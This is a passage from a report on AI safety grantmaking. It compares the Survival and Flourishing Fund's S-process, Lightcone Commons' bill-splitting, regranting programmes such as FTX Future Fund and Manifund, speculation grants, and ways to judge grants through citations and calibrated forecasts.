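Evaluators revise their curves as they discuss the applications. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn, the only funder that year, could also adjust the final amounts. The curves also show where the next dollar would have gone if there had been more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used them to recommend grants for other donors to make.

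### Why one enthusiast can be enough

Suppose three evaluators have $100,000 each. Each has a different favourite project, values its first dollar at 10, and sees no value in the other two evaluators' favourites. All three value the first dollar given to a fourth project, Delta, at 4. For every project, the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000. After an evaluator has put the whole $100,000 into a favourite, the next dollar there is still worth 5, so Delta gets nothing. If the evaluators averaged their first-dollar values instead, Delta would rank first, with 4 against 3.3 for each favourite.

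The S-process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that every evaluator is excited about, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund intends (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). An evaluator who strongly disagrees with a grant can publicly disendorse it, but the grant can still go ahead. In 2025, the fund recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, although at least two evaluators disendorsed the grant.

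The fund added a Synthetic Mean Recommender in 2025 to give some weight to broad agreement. This is a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's, scaled so that each person has equal influence. In the example above, its first $30,000 would all go to Delta.

The 2025 results show how the two approaches differ. The fund had divided its twelve evaluators into a Main Track of six people and two specialised tracks, Freedom and Fairness, with three people each. These are some of its recommendations, in thousands of dollars:

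| Project | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 286 | 47 | 48 | 402 | 783 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| Ovelle Bio | 559 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 667 |

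The Centre for the Governance of AI looks like a real Delta. The six Main Track evaluators gave it nothing, but the average of all twelve opinions was high enough for it to receive $431,000. This is only a likely reading, because strong support from the Fairness evaluators alone could have raised the average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PIBBSS, both research organisations, got nearly all their money from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Synthetic Mean. Ovelle Bio also received money from the Synthetic Mean, so averaging did not protect the fund from controversy.

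Broad support still mattered for large grants. Of the 88 recommendations, 30 got all their money from a single track. These averaged about $151,000, against $514,000 for the rest, and made up 13 per cent of the total money recommended. Every recommendation above $1 million had money from at least two tracks. The published figures don't separate the evaluators within a track, so they can't show how many grants depended on one person.

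### Enthusiasm against agreement

The fund's preference for enthusiasm conflicts with the golden-ticket result, in which rejected papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did worse than those with the highest average scores. The UK fellowship trial suggests why, since the correlation between individual reviewers' scores there was only about 0.18. Suppose S-process evaluators are like those reviewers, and whatever they agree on reflects true quality.

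Suppose one of twelve evaluators puts a project two standard deviations above average and the other eleven consider it average, while all twelve put a second project half a standard deviation above average. On these assumptions, the first project's expected quality is 0.12 standard deviations above average and the second's is 0.36. The second project also has a better chance of being exceptional in this calculation, so it is the better choice even for a funder hoping for rare, enormous successes.

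So the S-process needs enthusiasts who know something that the others don't. There are reasons to think they sometimes do. The funder chooses which evaluators to trust, whereas a conference assigns reviewers. Evaluators discuss their disagreements, so an enthusiast can explain what the others missed, and the others can look for a flaw in the enthusiast's reasoning. An evaluator who puts more money into one project also has less for the others, while a conference reviewer can give every paper a top score.

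The fund also mostly gives organisations general support, with the aim of reducing risks rather than earning citations. These differences make the golden-ticket result a weak predictor of how the S-process will perform, but they don't show that the S-process performs well.

The fund has each evaluator's initial and final curves, so it could calculate which projects the Synthetic Mean would have funded in past rounds if it had controlled all the money. It could then ask people who took no part in those rounds to rate the projects' results, without telling them which method had favoured each project. Many of the projects that only the Synthetic Mean would have chosen got no money, so nobody can say what a grant would have done for them. But among projects that did get grants, the fund could check whether the average valuation or the highest one better predicted later ratings.

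A cleaner test would set aside a few million dollars in the next round for projects on which the two methods disagree, and choose among them by lottery. The Synthetic Mean's 2025 grants can't serve as a test because all 31 projects it supported also received money from at least one track.

The evaluators can share their own initial and final curves without waiting for the fund, whose rules allow this if they respect colleagues' anonymity and applicants' privacy. Data from 2023 might also be useful. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains that it and a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants, ran the process at the same time that year, with similar applicants but different evaluators. If neither group saw the other's valuations first, comparing them would show how much a grant depends on who evaluates it.

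### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

The fund expected to give between $10 million and $20 million in 2025 and ended up recommending $34.33 million. The money was spread very unevenly across the tracks:

| Track | Evaluators | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6m to $12m | $14.97m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2m to $4m | $13.99m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2m to $4m | $1.80m |
| Synthetic Mean | – | – | $3.58m |

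The three Freedom evaluators directed nearly eight times as much money as the three Fairness evaluators. Tallinn's curves for the evaluators, together with any final adjustments, determined these amounts, so he presumably valued the Freedom evaluators' choices more. But applications that targeted only freedom received $1.11 million, less than the $3.6 million for those that targeted only fairness, so he was not simply funding more work on freedom. The Survival and Flourishing Fund notes that evaluators often recommended projects outside their track's theme.

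When three people direct $14 million after the fund had planned for at most $4 million, the money goes much further down their lists. The outcome then depends more on where they think each project's funding should stop than on how they value its first dollar. Evaluators probably think less hard about these stopping points than about their favourite projects, so a funder who expects extra money should tell them early.

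Some of the 2025 money came as matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only as the organisation raised money from other donors. Each organisation chose a matching rate between $0.25 and $4 for every outside dollar. The program rated applicants higher if they accepted pledges, because it counted the good that the outside money would do.

The organisations had to raise about $15.4 million elsewhere to collect all $8.83 million in pledges that the fund listed. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose the lowest rate, so it needed $2.8 million from others to collect $696,000. If those donors would have given anyway, the pledge brought in no new money, and the organisation got a better rating for already being good at fundraising. The last deadlines passed on 30 September 2026, so the fund could now ask the outside donors whether the pledges influenced them.

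The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds and tracks for 2026. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* assigned $10 million to $20 million of this to the six Main Track evaluators. The main round came to $63.13 million for 114 organisations. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder, and his $29 million was nearly half the total. The average grant rose from about $390,000 to about $554,000.

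People can still overrule the program. The panel of nine outside groups was meant to do this, and the fund did it when it withdrew John Wentworth's grant over his public statements. A year earlier, the fund had recommended $258,000 for his research, with support from the Main Track, the Freedom Track and the Synthetic Mean. A final veto can stop a harmful grant, but it also means that an applicant who convinces the evaluators can lose the money for reasons that nobody entered into the program.

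### Nine minutes per application

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has evaluated applications for the fund four times, thinks the 2026 process came under serious strain. Each evaluator was supposed to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications that had passed a first filter, or about nine minutes per application, including meetings and writing notes. Fast Grants' reviewers were about as quick, but they had more obvious bets to choose from.

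In 2026, each of the twelve evaluators influenced an average of about $5.3 million, or $175,000 for each of the 30 hours. Mowshowitz spent more time than that, in some rounds several times more, and already knew many of the applicants. He still felt short of time and found it impossible to keep so many applications in his head. He partly blames the procedure, because it made evaluators return to every application several times without learning much.

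He is still positive about the method overall, and saw enough good projects in 2026 to spend far more than the round had. But he wrote his account partly to attract funders to Lightcone Commons, where he is a paid evaluator, so his complaints about the method are more convincing than his praise.

A funder could get more careful evaluations from the same hours by letting people specialise. If each of twelve evaluators covered a quarter of the 200 applications, each application would have three readers, who would spend 36 minutes apiece on it. The UK trial's figures suggest that three reviewers are much less consistent as a group than twelve, but those reviewers did not get four times as long to read. Specialising also helps in the S-process if evaluators give lower scores to proposals close to their own work, as researchers did in the medical school experiment. An evaluator who did this while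 covering everything would put the projects they understand best at a disadvantage. If they cover only their own specialty, they are strict with every project on their list, so their strictness doesn't change the grants.

The main risk of having evaluators specialise is that an unusual project may never reach the one evaluator who would have strongly supported it. Someone has to decide which evaluators read which projects, and a project between two fields could easily be assigned to no one.

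### AI help for evaluators

The fund used AI in perhaps five to ten ways in 2026. One tool used a checklist to suggest improvements to evaluators' notes. The checklist had seven features that the most helpful notes in earlier rounds shared. The fund meant it as advice, but at least one evaluator seems to have thought it was a required way of judging proposals. Mowshowitz says the tools helped a lot and thinks the fund missed several easy improvements.

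Lightcone Commons gives evaluators its own tools and a generous allowance for using AI models, and lets them work however they like. This freedom is useful because the S-process gains from having a dozen evaluators only if they notice different things. If they all read the same AI summary of an application, they will probably overlook the same details, and twelve opinions may contain little more information than three. A funder could test for this by hiding the AI summaries from half the evaluators and comparing the level of agreement within each half. More agreement among those who saw the summaries would be a warning sign, unless their choices also turned out better.

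### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong, launched Lightcone Commons for funders who want to share evaluators and costs. The nonprofit's head, Oliver Habryka, helped develop the software for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, gives two principles: people fund what they value most, and if a project appeals to several funders, each one's share of the bill matches their share of the combined budgets.

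Suppose funder A has $300,000 and wants to give a project up to $150,000, while funder B has $100,000 and wants to give it up to $100,000. Both want to fund the first $100,000, and A's budget is three times B's, so A pays $75,000 and B pays $25,000. Only A wants to fund the next $50,000, so A pays all of it. The project gets $150,000, and A pays $125,000 of it. Without B, A would have paid the full $150,000, so A has $25,000 more for other projects.

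Habryka designed the bill-splitting rule to solve a familiar problem among donors, who each want to be the last to fund a good charity. If others pay for it, they can keep their own money for causes that only they care about. Investors, by contrast, want to get into a good company first because early shares are cheap. Under the rule, neither funder has to wait for the other.

The rule doesn't remove the temptation entirely. If B leaves the project off the list, A pays the full $150,000 and B saves $25,000. Evaluators who share a favourite face the same choice. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100,000 each, both think Gamma is the best project, and Gamma can use $100,000. If both are honest, each gives Gamma $50,000 and has $50,000 left for their own second choice. If Bob pretends not to like Gamma, Alice funds it alone and Bob's second choice gets $100,000. If both pretend, Gamma gets nothing.

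Mowshowitz says evaluators can game the S-process a little, but thinks it's obvious when they do. He credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund with keeping out people who try. This is plausible for a dozen people who discuss their reasons with one another. Lightcone Commons has some protection too, because funders and evaluators can normally see one another's priorities, and no round ends until every funder has approved the final amounts. But it allows evaluators to use pseudonyms and doesn't require them to attend meetings or explain their choices. As more money and more strangers join, it will get harder to tell a strategic omission from an honest difference of opinion.

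### What applicants have to gain

Because the S-process rewards enthusiasm, it also changes how people apply. Applicants to an ordinary panel have to avoid offending anyone, so their safest choice is to remove unusual ideas from a proposal. They can keep those ideas in an S-process application, because a few evaluators who dislike the project do little damage if another loves it. This suits a field where people are still looking for the best ideas.

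It also suits people who are good at winning over one person. If a misleading pitch has a 10 per cent chance of fooling any given evaluator, and evaluators judge independently, it has a 47 per cent chance of fooling at least one of six and a 72 per cent chance of fooling at least one of twelve. One fooled evaluator controls only part of the money, and colleagues may notice the problem during discussion. But adding evaluators does not protect a funder the way adding reviewers to an averaged panel would. For large grants, funders could require a second evaluator, who need not share the first one's enthusiasm, to confirm that the applicant has done what they claimed.

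### What else Lightcone Commons changed

Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months instead of every year, and carries late applications over to the next round. Its evaluators don't have to read every application. Most applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund need a speculation grant before evaluators will consider them, although evaluators can make exceptions. Lightcone Commons drops this requirement and the automatic better rating for matching pledges. Its evaluators judge for themselves whether a pledge would bring in new money.

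Habryka did not want special tracks either, but sponsors can promote their own themes. For example, the nonprofit Ought sponsors an entry route to Lightcone Commons called *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, and applications through it also enter the standard round. This seems better than the 2025 tracks, because a sponsor can attract proposals on a theme without anyone guessing in advance how much money the theme deserves.

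Also unlike the S-process, Lightcone Commons lets no funder or evaluator block a grant that someone else wants to make. Lightcone can refuse to process a payment through its own nonprofit or company, but the funder can then pay the grantee directly. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund had worked this way, a funder who still wanted to support Wentworth could have done so within the round. But a harmful project also needs only one willing funder, and Lightcone Commons has no equivalent of the panel of nine groups.

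Funders see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money, and they can leave any time before the round ends. After locking in their amounts, they have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons permanently bars anyone who doesn't. Habryka estimates that deciding takes a funder two or three hours if they bring a trusted evaluator, about 10 hours if they have to work out which evaluators to trust, and about 50 hours if they want to choose projects personally.

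Evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 hours per round. In return they receive 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them. Lightcone Commons takes a further 3 per cent, which also covers checking grantees and sending out the money. A $100,000 grant therefore costs a funder up to $105,000, though large funders get a discount.

Lightcone Commons came to expect $45 million for its first round. If all of it had gone through the fifteen confirmed evaluators at the full rate, they would have earned an average of $60,000 each, or $750 to $1,000 an hour for 60 to 80 hours of work. The real figure is probably lower because of discounts and because funders can choose projects themselves. Even so, the fee could attract capable people who would never take a full-time grantmaking job.

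But the fee depends on how much money evaluators move, not on how well the grants turn out. An evaluator who thinks a funder should keep half the money for next year loses income by saying so. Evaluators also earn more if funders like their reasoning, which may favour people who write persuasively. Lightcone Commons could hold back part of the fee for a year and pay it only after someone has reviewed the evaluator's grants.

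The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025, and some of the evaluators and funders Lightcone now works with could also influence its funding. Habryka personally selects any evaluators whom funders don't bring with them. He wants a wide variety of views on the platform, but his choices determine which views new funders find there.

Lightcone Commons has since published a report on its first round, which was on course to be far larger than the $15 million to $25 million Habryka had expected at launch. For a new funder, the most useful information from any round will be how the money was divided among the evaluators. If two or three people directed most of it, the platform is working more like a small foundation than a pool of fifteen independent opinions, and a funder should examine their past grants before joining.

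## Regrantors and speculation grants

A funder can also skip the shared round and give individuals, called regrantors, budgets to spend as they see fit. Most regrantors have other jobs, often in AI safety research, and make a few grants a year to projects they happen to know about.

The main argument for regranting is local knowledge. Large funders don't hear about every good opportunity, according to FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), and someone who has mentored a researcher for months knows things that an application form wouldn't reveal. One person can also decide in a day, and 20 people with different tastes will back projects that a single team would turn down. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible,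 since most people who work in a field know of one or two neglected projects. But it supports giving each regrantor a small budget, because a regrantor's tenth idea may be no better than the professional's.

The same closeness tempts regrantors to favour their friends. Li measured this insider bias on large committees, but a regrantor decides alone, so no other reviewers can offset it. Regrantors may also duplicate one another's work or fund something harmful. As with evaluators in the S-process, adding regrantors makes it more likely that at least one of them will mistake a bad project for a good one.

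### The FTX Future Fund

The largest experiment with regranting was the Future Fund's, which began in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund started with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by April. It gave them budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, which expired after about six months. Staff usually approved a proposed grant within 72 hours, checking mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, partly according to whether it later funded the same projects itself.

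In June, FTX Future Fund (2022) compared regranting with its two other ways of choosing grants. The figures cover all the fund's causes, and AI accounted for 60 of the 168 regrants.

| Route | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31m | $185,000 |
| Open call (over 1,700 applications) | 69 | $27m | $390,000 |
| Staff's own choices | 25 | $73m | $2.9m |

The staff liked regranting best. It took them less than half as much time per dollar as the open call, and they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects. But that comparison excludes the hours regrantors spent, and the staff were judging their own programme before most of the projects had produced anything.

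Staff also thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, on their own judgement. So the regrantors seem to have been useful mainly for finding projects, and much less for recognising merit that staff missed. If so, a funder might get most of the benefit by asking well-connected people for tips. The Future Fund's public form for recommending grants produced little of use, but anyone could fill it in, whereas the fund chose and paid its regrantors.

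The fund also had more than 50 "grant recommenders", who could propose grants but had no budgets, and it partly randomised who got which role. Comparing the two groups could have been a better test of whether having a budget makes people look harder for projects to fund, but the June update gives no separate results for recommenders.

The programme was also less decentralised than its size suggests. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the $31 million, while the 110 grants below $50,000 totalled $2 million. But some small and medium grants fit the theory well. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to choose it over a job at a law firm.

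On 11 November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that they probably could not honour many grants. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) describes a student who had started a PhD at Cambridge expecting a $158,000 grant that never arrived. He left in February. Recipients who had been paid worried that FTX's creditors would demand the money back, and some tried to return it before anyone asked.

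The staff had planned a systematic review of the regranting trial for that autumn, but they do not seem to have published one. The collapse also showed that regranting does not reduce the risk of relying on one source of money. More than 100 people could choose grants, but the money for all the grants came from one fortune. A funder can lower the risk of broken promises by moving a regrantor's whole budget to an independent charity before the regrantor offers any of it, though in a case like FTX's, creditors might still have pursued the charity.

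### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund revived the idea in 2023 on a much smaller scale. Manifund launched with 14 regrantors, who had $50,000 to $400,000 each, and it publishes almost every grant along with the regrantor's reasons. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects since then, worth $5.1 million in total, from 22 regrantors. These are the early grants it is proudest of:

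| Recipient | Regrants | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in neural networks during training | $143,000, August 2023 | Merged into Resolution, which received $160m |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | Grew from 8 people to about 40 |
| WMDP, a test of models' hazardous knowledge | $190,000, January 2024 | Became a standard test for methods that remove such knowledge |
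| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $38,000, 2023 to 2024 | Went from part-time to five full-time staff |
| Joseph Bloom and Neuronpedia, interpretability tools | $27,500, July 2023 | DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia's tools |
| Rob Long, AI consciousness research | $7,200, October 2023 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2m |

This is an impressive list for $741,000, but Manifund chose it in hindsight, and central funders could draw up a similar one. Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund when the regrantors funded it. Long's grant looks like better evidence for regranting. Joel Becker, the regrantor, paid for five weeks of Long's time so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs.

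Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) tries to estimate the value of the Timaeus grant by treating the charity as a start-up. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023. If it deserves credit for 20 per cent of Resolution's $160 million, the later "investment" is $32 million, or 53 times as much. On that basis, the regrantors' $143,000 stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the total regranting budget to date ($5.2 million).

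The analogy leaves out dilution. Manifund assumes that a charity sells the same share of itself every year. If that share were 20 per cent, the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would each have reduced the early donors' stake by a fifth, leaving 51 per cent of it. Their return would be 27-fold, or $3.9 million, which no longer covers the budget. The bigger problem is that a charity can raise money without making AI safer. Timaeus got $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund a few months after the regrants, and might well have got it without them. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, makes a more modest and more convincing claim for Manifund, that the grant let Timaeus start several months sooner. Its founder also thinks the regrantors' public backing helped with later funders.

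Richardson, who works at Manifund, also listed three regrants that seemed a poor fit for the programme. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to one of the Center's projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a well-funded research group, for a benchmark so confidential that outsiders could not judge it. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, which already had several funders and may have been growing too fast. Manifund objected that donors could have supported such organisations without a regrantor's help, but it did not call the grants bad.

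Hendrycks disputed his inclusion, pointing to his earlier WMDP grant, which he said was similar but had had more time to show results. Manifund now counts that grant among its best. A rule against regrantors funding their own organisations' projects might therefore have prevented one of the programme's successes. Requiring a second regrantor to agree would be a milder safeguard, and would have suited a grant of $190,000.

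Public records show that regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million in the 2025 programme, which ran until June 2026. Manifund (2025) had described the programme as seeding early-stage projects with $5,000 to $50,000, but a quarter of the money went to two organisations that regrantors already admired, Forethought ($365,000) and Lightcone Infrastructure ($135,000). Five regrantors backed Forethought and four backed Lightcone, but they could read one another's comments before giving, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent judgments would be. One regrantor gave about half of their remaining budget to Lightcone while noting that the money had been meant for a different kind of grant.

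Recipients also become regrantors. Gavin Leech received $9,000 from two regrantors for a review of AI safety research in 2024, and had his own regranting budget the following year. People who do good work may well have good judgement too. But the group is small, and a newcomer who knows nobody in it has to rely on a regrantor noticing their public proposal.

Manifund wants $5 million for 2026, enough for perhaps 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 newer ones with $50,000 each. It is also asking staff at AI companies to pay for part of their own regranting budgets. People are probably careful with their own money, but these staff may be reluctant to fund someone who criticises their employer.

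### Funds run by one person

Some regrantors go on to run something closer to a fund. Marcus Abramovitch, who backed Timaeus and Apollo early, has led Manifund's Falcon Fund since April 2026. The fund promises decisions within a week, but when he renewed its call for proposals in September, with $500,000 on offer, it had made only five grants, about one a month, worth $140,000 in total. Manifund counted 17 proposals on the fund's page by 1 November.

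Manifund expects the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund to give about $40 million in 2026, 20 times what all of Manifund's regrantors gave in their 2025 programme. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded the fund in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, and several donors pool their money in it. The fund says it has made more than 150 grants. It has about one full-time member of staff, so its expected giving per staff member is well above the roughly $23 million per grantmaker at Coefficient Giving.

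Outsiders can see very little of this. The fund takes no open applications and publishes no yearly totals. Manifund's database puts the fund's giving so far at $47 million but itemises only 9 per cent of that. Zhang's donors presumably know more, and they can leave if they are unhappy. Some urgent grants may also need to stay private. But nobody else can learn from the record, which is unfortunate because 150 grants made quickly by one person would be among the best evidence available on how well individual discretion works.

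### How speculation grants work

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ties its individual budgets to its main round. In 2022 it gave about 20 volunteers budgets totaling $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. It now has about 40 of these "speculators". Each typically has $400,000 to $500,000, and their combined budget of about $20 million comes entirely from Tallinn. In 2023 speculators could also spend their balances on applicants to Lightspeed Grants.

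A speculator can approve a grant as soon as a week after an application arrives. If the main round later results in a larger recommended grant, the fund subtracts what the speculator has already given. If the recommended grant is smaller, the project keeps the speculator's grant.

The round also decides how much the speculator can spend next. Its evaluators' estimates of what each dollar is worth, which the S-process already collects, give every speculation grant a value V. The best dollar in the round counts as 1, so a $50,000 grant has a value of at most $50,000. Tallinn then chooses a total sum for replenishing budgets, and the speculator's budget becomes

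old budget − grant + V × m,

where m is Tallinn's sum divided by the total value of all the speculation grants. In SFF's example, Alice starts with $200,000 and grants $50,000. The evaluators value the grant at $33,000 and m is 3, so she ends up with $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. With the same m, she would have broken even at a value of about $16,700. Because m is the same for everyone and Tallinn's sum is fixed, speculators are competing for shares of it. If Alice is also an evaluator, the program ignores her own valuations.

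Lightcone Commons has a simpler version. A funder can give an invited "direct grantor" a budget to spend immediately. If the grantor pays a project $10,000 and the next round allocates $40,000 to it, $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $30,000. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 lower. Lightcone Commons encourages funders to add to the budgets of grantors whose choices did very well and to repay part of a near miss. Each funder can also decide whether to review these grants first, have staff run through a checklist, or let them go out unchecked.

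### Predicting evaluators and finding good projects

Both systems reward a grantor for predicting what later evaluators will like. SFF openly tells speculators this, and says that if they accept the cost, they may back projects the evaluators won't value. Repayment does help with donors' habit of waiting for one another, which Lightcone Commons' bill-splitting rule also addresses. A commenter on Manifund's Timaeus post observed that small donors would have a reason to give early to projects a large funder was likely to support if that funder repaid them.

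Suppose a project costs $10,000 and does one unit of good if it starts now, or 0.9 if it waits for the next funding round. The round has a 90 per cent chance of funding a mainstream project and a 20 per cent chance of funding an odd one. A project turned down in that round doesn't happen.

| | Mainstream project | Odd project |
|---|---|---|
| Good that an early grant adds | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Expected cost after repayment | $1,000 | $8,000 |
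| Good added per $1,000 of that cost | 0.19 | 0.10 |

If money is scarce, the repayment rule gives the right incentive. Starting the mainstream project early improves it at almost no extra cost, because the round would probably have paid for it anyway. Repayment also lets a grantor who picks such projects keep making grants. Over successive rounds, a $100,000 budget supports about $1 million of grants if 90 per cent is repaid, but only $125,000 if 20 per cent is.

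If the grantor's time is scarce, grants should be compared by the good each one adds, and the odd project adds four times as much as the mainstream one. Even if it were only a quarter as valuable, it would still come out slightly ahead. AI safety looks more like this case. Its larger funders are shorter of staff than of money, and more than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had yet to make a grant by June 2022, so a lack of money wasn't holding them back at that point. A funder in this position should be willing to refill the budget of a grantor who makes thoughtful grants that the round rejects.

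The evaluators can also be wrong about a project, or see it too early. An experiment that shows an idea doesn't work can be well worth $10,000, but evaluators in the next round have no reason to give it more money. A finished project that needs no more money has the same problem under Lightcone Commons' rule. Other projects need a year before they have anything to show. Lightcone Commons now hopes to run a round every month. That would spare applicants a long wait but give an unusual project less time to prove itself before the grantor's bill is due.

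Speculators may find it easy to learn evaluators' tastes, because five of the 18 speculators whom SFF names are also among Lightcone Commons' 15 confirmed evaluators. Speculators' guesses also influence what evaluators see, since more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in SFF's past rounds had received a speculation grant. If speculators wrongly expect evaluators to dislike an idea, the evaluators may never see it. Funders could weaken these incentives, as with evaluators' fees, by holding back part of each reward until the project has results.

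### Making every scientist a regrantor

In 2014 the computer scientist Johan Bollen and colleagues proposed a far more radical version for the whole of science. Every scientist would receive the same basic sum each year, with no application, and would have to pass on a fixed share of everything they received to other scientists of their choice. If the basic sum is B and the share is F, average income settles at

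B / (1 − F).

If each scientist were given $100,000 and passed on half of everything they received, including money from colleagues, the average scientist would receive $200,000, give away $100,000 and keep $100,000. A scientist whom no colleague chose would keep $50,000.

Bollen and colleagues simulated this by assuming that scientists would give to the people they cite. The simulation distributed money much as the big US science agencies do, without the cost of proposals and review panels. But a similar distribution doesn't mean the science would be as good. Citing someone also involves no money, whereas real donors might trade favours.

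The proposal would bar gifts to close collaborators, which in AI safety would rule out valuable grants based on first-hand knowledge. Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor behind Timaeus, knew its founder's work because he had mentored him. Equal basic payments would also require someone to decide who counts as an AI safety researcher, and newcomers would be excluded until someone admitted them. A funder could try a modest version by giving each established grantee an extra 5 per cent of their grant to pass on to someone outside their own organisation.

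### A trial of regranting

No AI safety funder appears to have published a controlled comparison of regranting with central selection. The Future Fund's figures don't provide one, because its regrantors and staff made grants of very different sizes and the staff assessed all the grants.

A funder could run a proper test of regranting for about $6 million. It would recruit 40 people it trusts and give 20 of them, chosen at random, $100,000 each to regrant. The other 20 would be paid the same for their time but could only recommend projects to the funder's staff, who would have $2 million for these recommendations and another $2 million for projects they found themselves. All three routes would have six months, the same check for harm and a limit of $50,000 per grant. If two routes proposed the same project, a coin toss would decide which one paid for it, and the funder would record the overlap.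 A year later, assessors who didn't know how each project had been chosen would rate the results and ask what other funding had been available. The funder would also count the hours everyone spent, including the regrantors.

At the average size of Manifund's recent grants, each route would make about 146 grants. That is enough to detect a difference of roughly 15 percentage points in the share of grants that assessors consider worthwhile, though the difference would have to be somewhat larger if each regrantor's grants tend to succeed or fail together. It is far too few to compare rare successes. If central selection produced one success like Timaeus per 300 grants and regranting produced two, there would be more than a one-in-five chance that neither route found any.

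Manifund could start with the records it already has, which would cost less than a trial. Assessors could compare its 2023 regrants with Long-Term Future Fund grants of similar size from the same year, without knowing which fund made each grant. This would be weaker evidence than a trial because the two funds attracted different projects, but three years have passed, so assessors can already judge the results.

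## Ways to judge a grant without counting citations

Anyone comparing Manifund's old regrants with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants would need a way to tell which projects turned out well. Most metascience studies would use citation counts, but these measure only part of what AI safety grants pay for.

### What citations leave out

Much of the field's research never goes through a journal. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of papers on AI and human values, mentions the widespread practice of uploading work quickly and avoiding peer review. Formal papers also draw on informal work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites company blogs, Substack newsletters and the 2019 LessWrong post that introduced the term "gradient hacking", the idea that an AI could manipulate its own training. A database that covers only journals would not record that post's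 influence.

Citation counts also leave out software, laws and careers. 80,000 Hours points out that when governments set up AI safety institutes, many of the people they hired had gained their experience in grant-funded fellowships or research programmes. Those grants may have been among the most useful in the field, but citation counts would not show it.

In a small field, a funder's spending can also raise citation counts. If a funder pays 30 researchers to work on a topic, and each writes two papers a year that cite the topic's founding paper, that paper gains 60 citations a year whether or not the topic was a good choice. The funder could mistake the effect of its own spending for independent approval. It could exclude citations by its grantees, but a funder as large as Coefficient Giving might then have few left to count.

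Negative results may attract few citations even when they save other researchers years of work, and bad research can be well known. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted certain grants. Its examples of harmful grants include funding for low-quality research that discredited a promising approach.

Citations are still useful for comparing papers of the same age on similar technical subjects, as Wang did with rejected conference papers. They work better for groups of papers than for individual researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) drew on a collection of papers in which only 22 per cent of authors had more than one paper, so a typical author's citation record would depend on a single publication. Citations may also arrive too late for a funder with short AI timelines.

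### Forecasts made at the time of the grant

A grantmaker can write down what they expect from a grant and check it later. The forecast has to be specific, for example a 70 per cent chance that the team will release a working test for deception by 1 December 2027. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

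The Brier score measures how far forecasts are from results:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose Carol and Dan each forecast the outcomes of the same 20 grants, of which 12 succeed. Carol gives every grant a 60 per cent chance. Dan gives ten grants a 90 per cent chance, and nine of them succeed. He gives the other ten a 30 per cent chance, and three succeed. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Dan's forecasts would help a funder choose between the grants. His Brier score is 0.15 and Carol's is 0.24 (lower is better).

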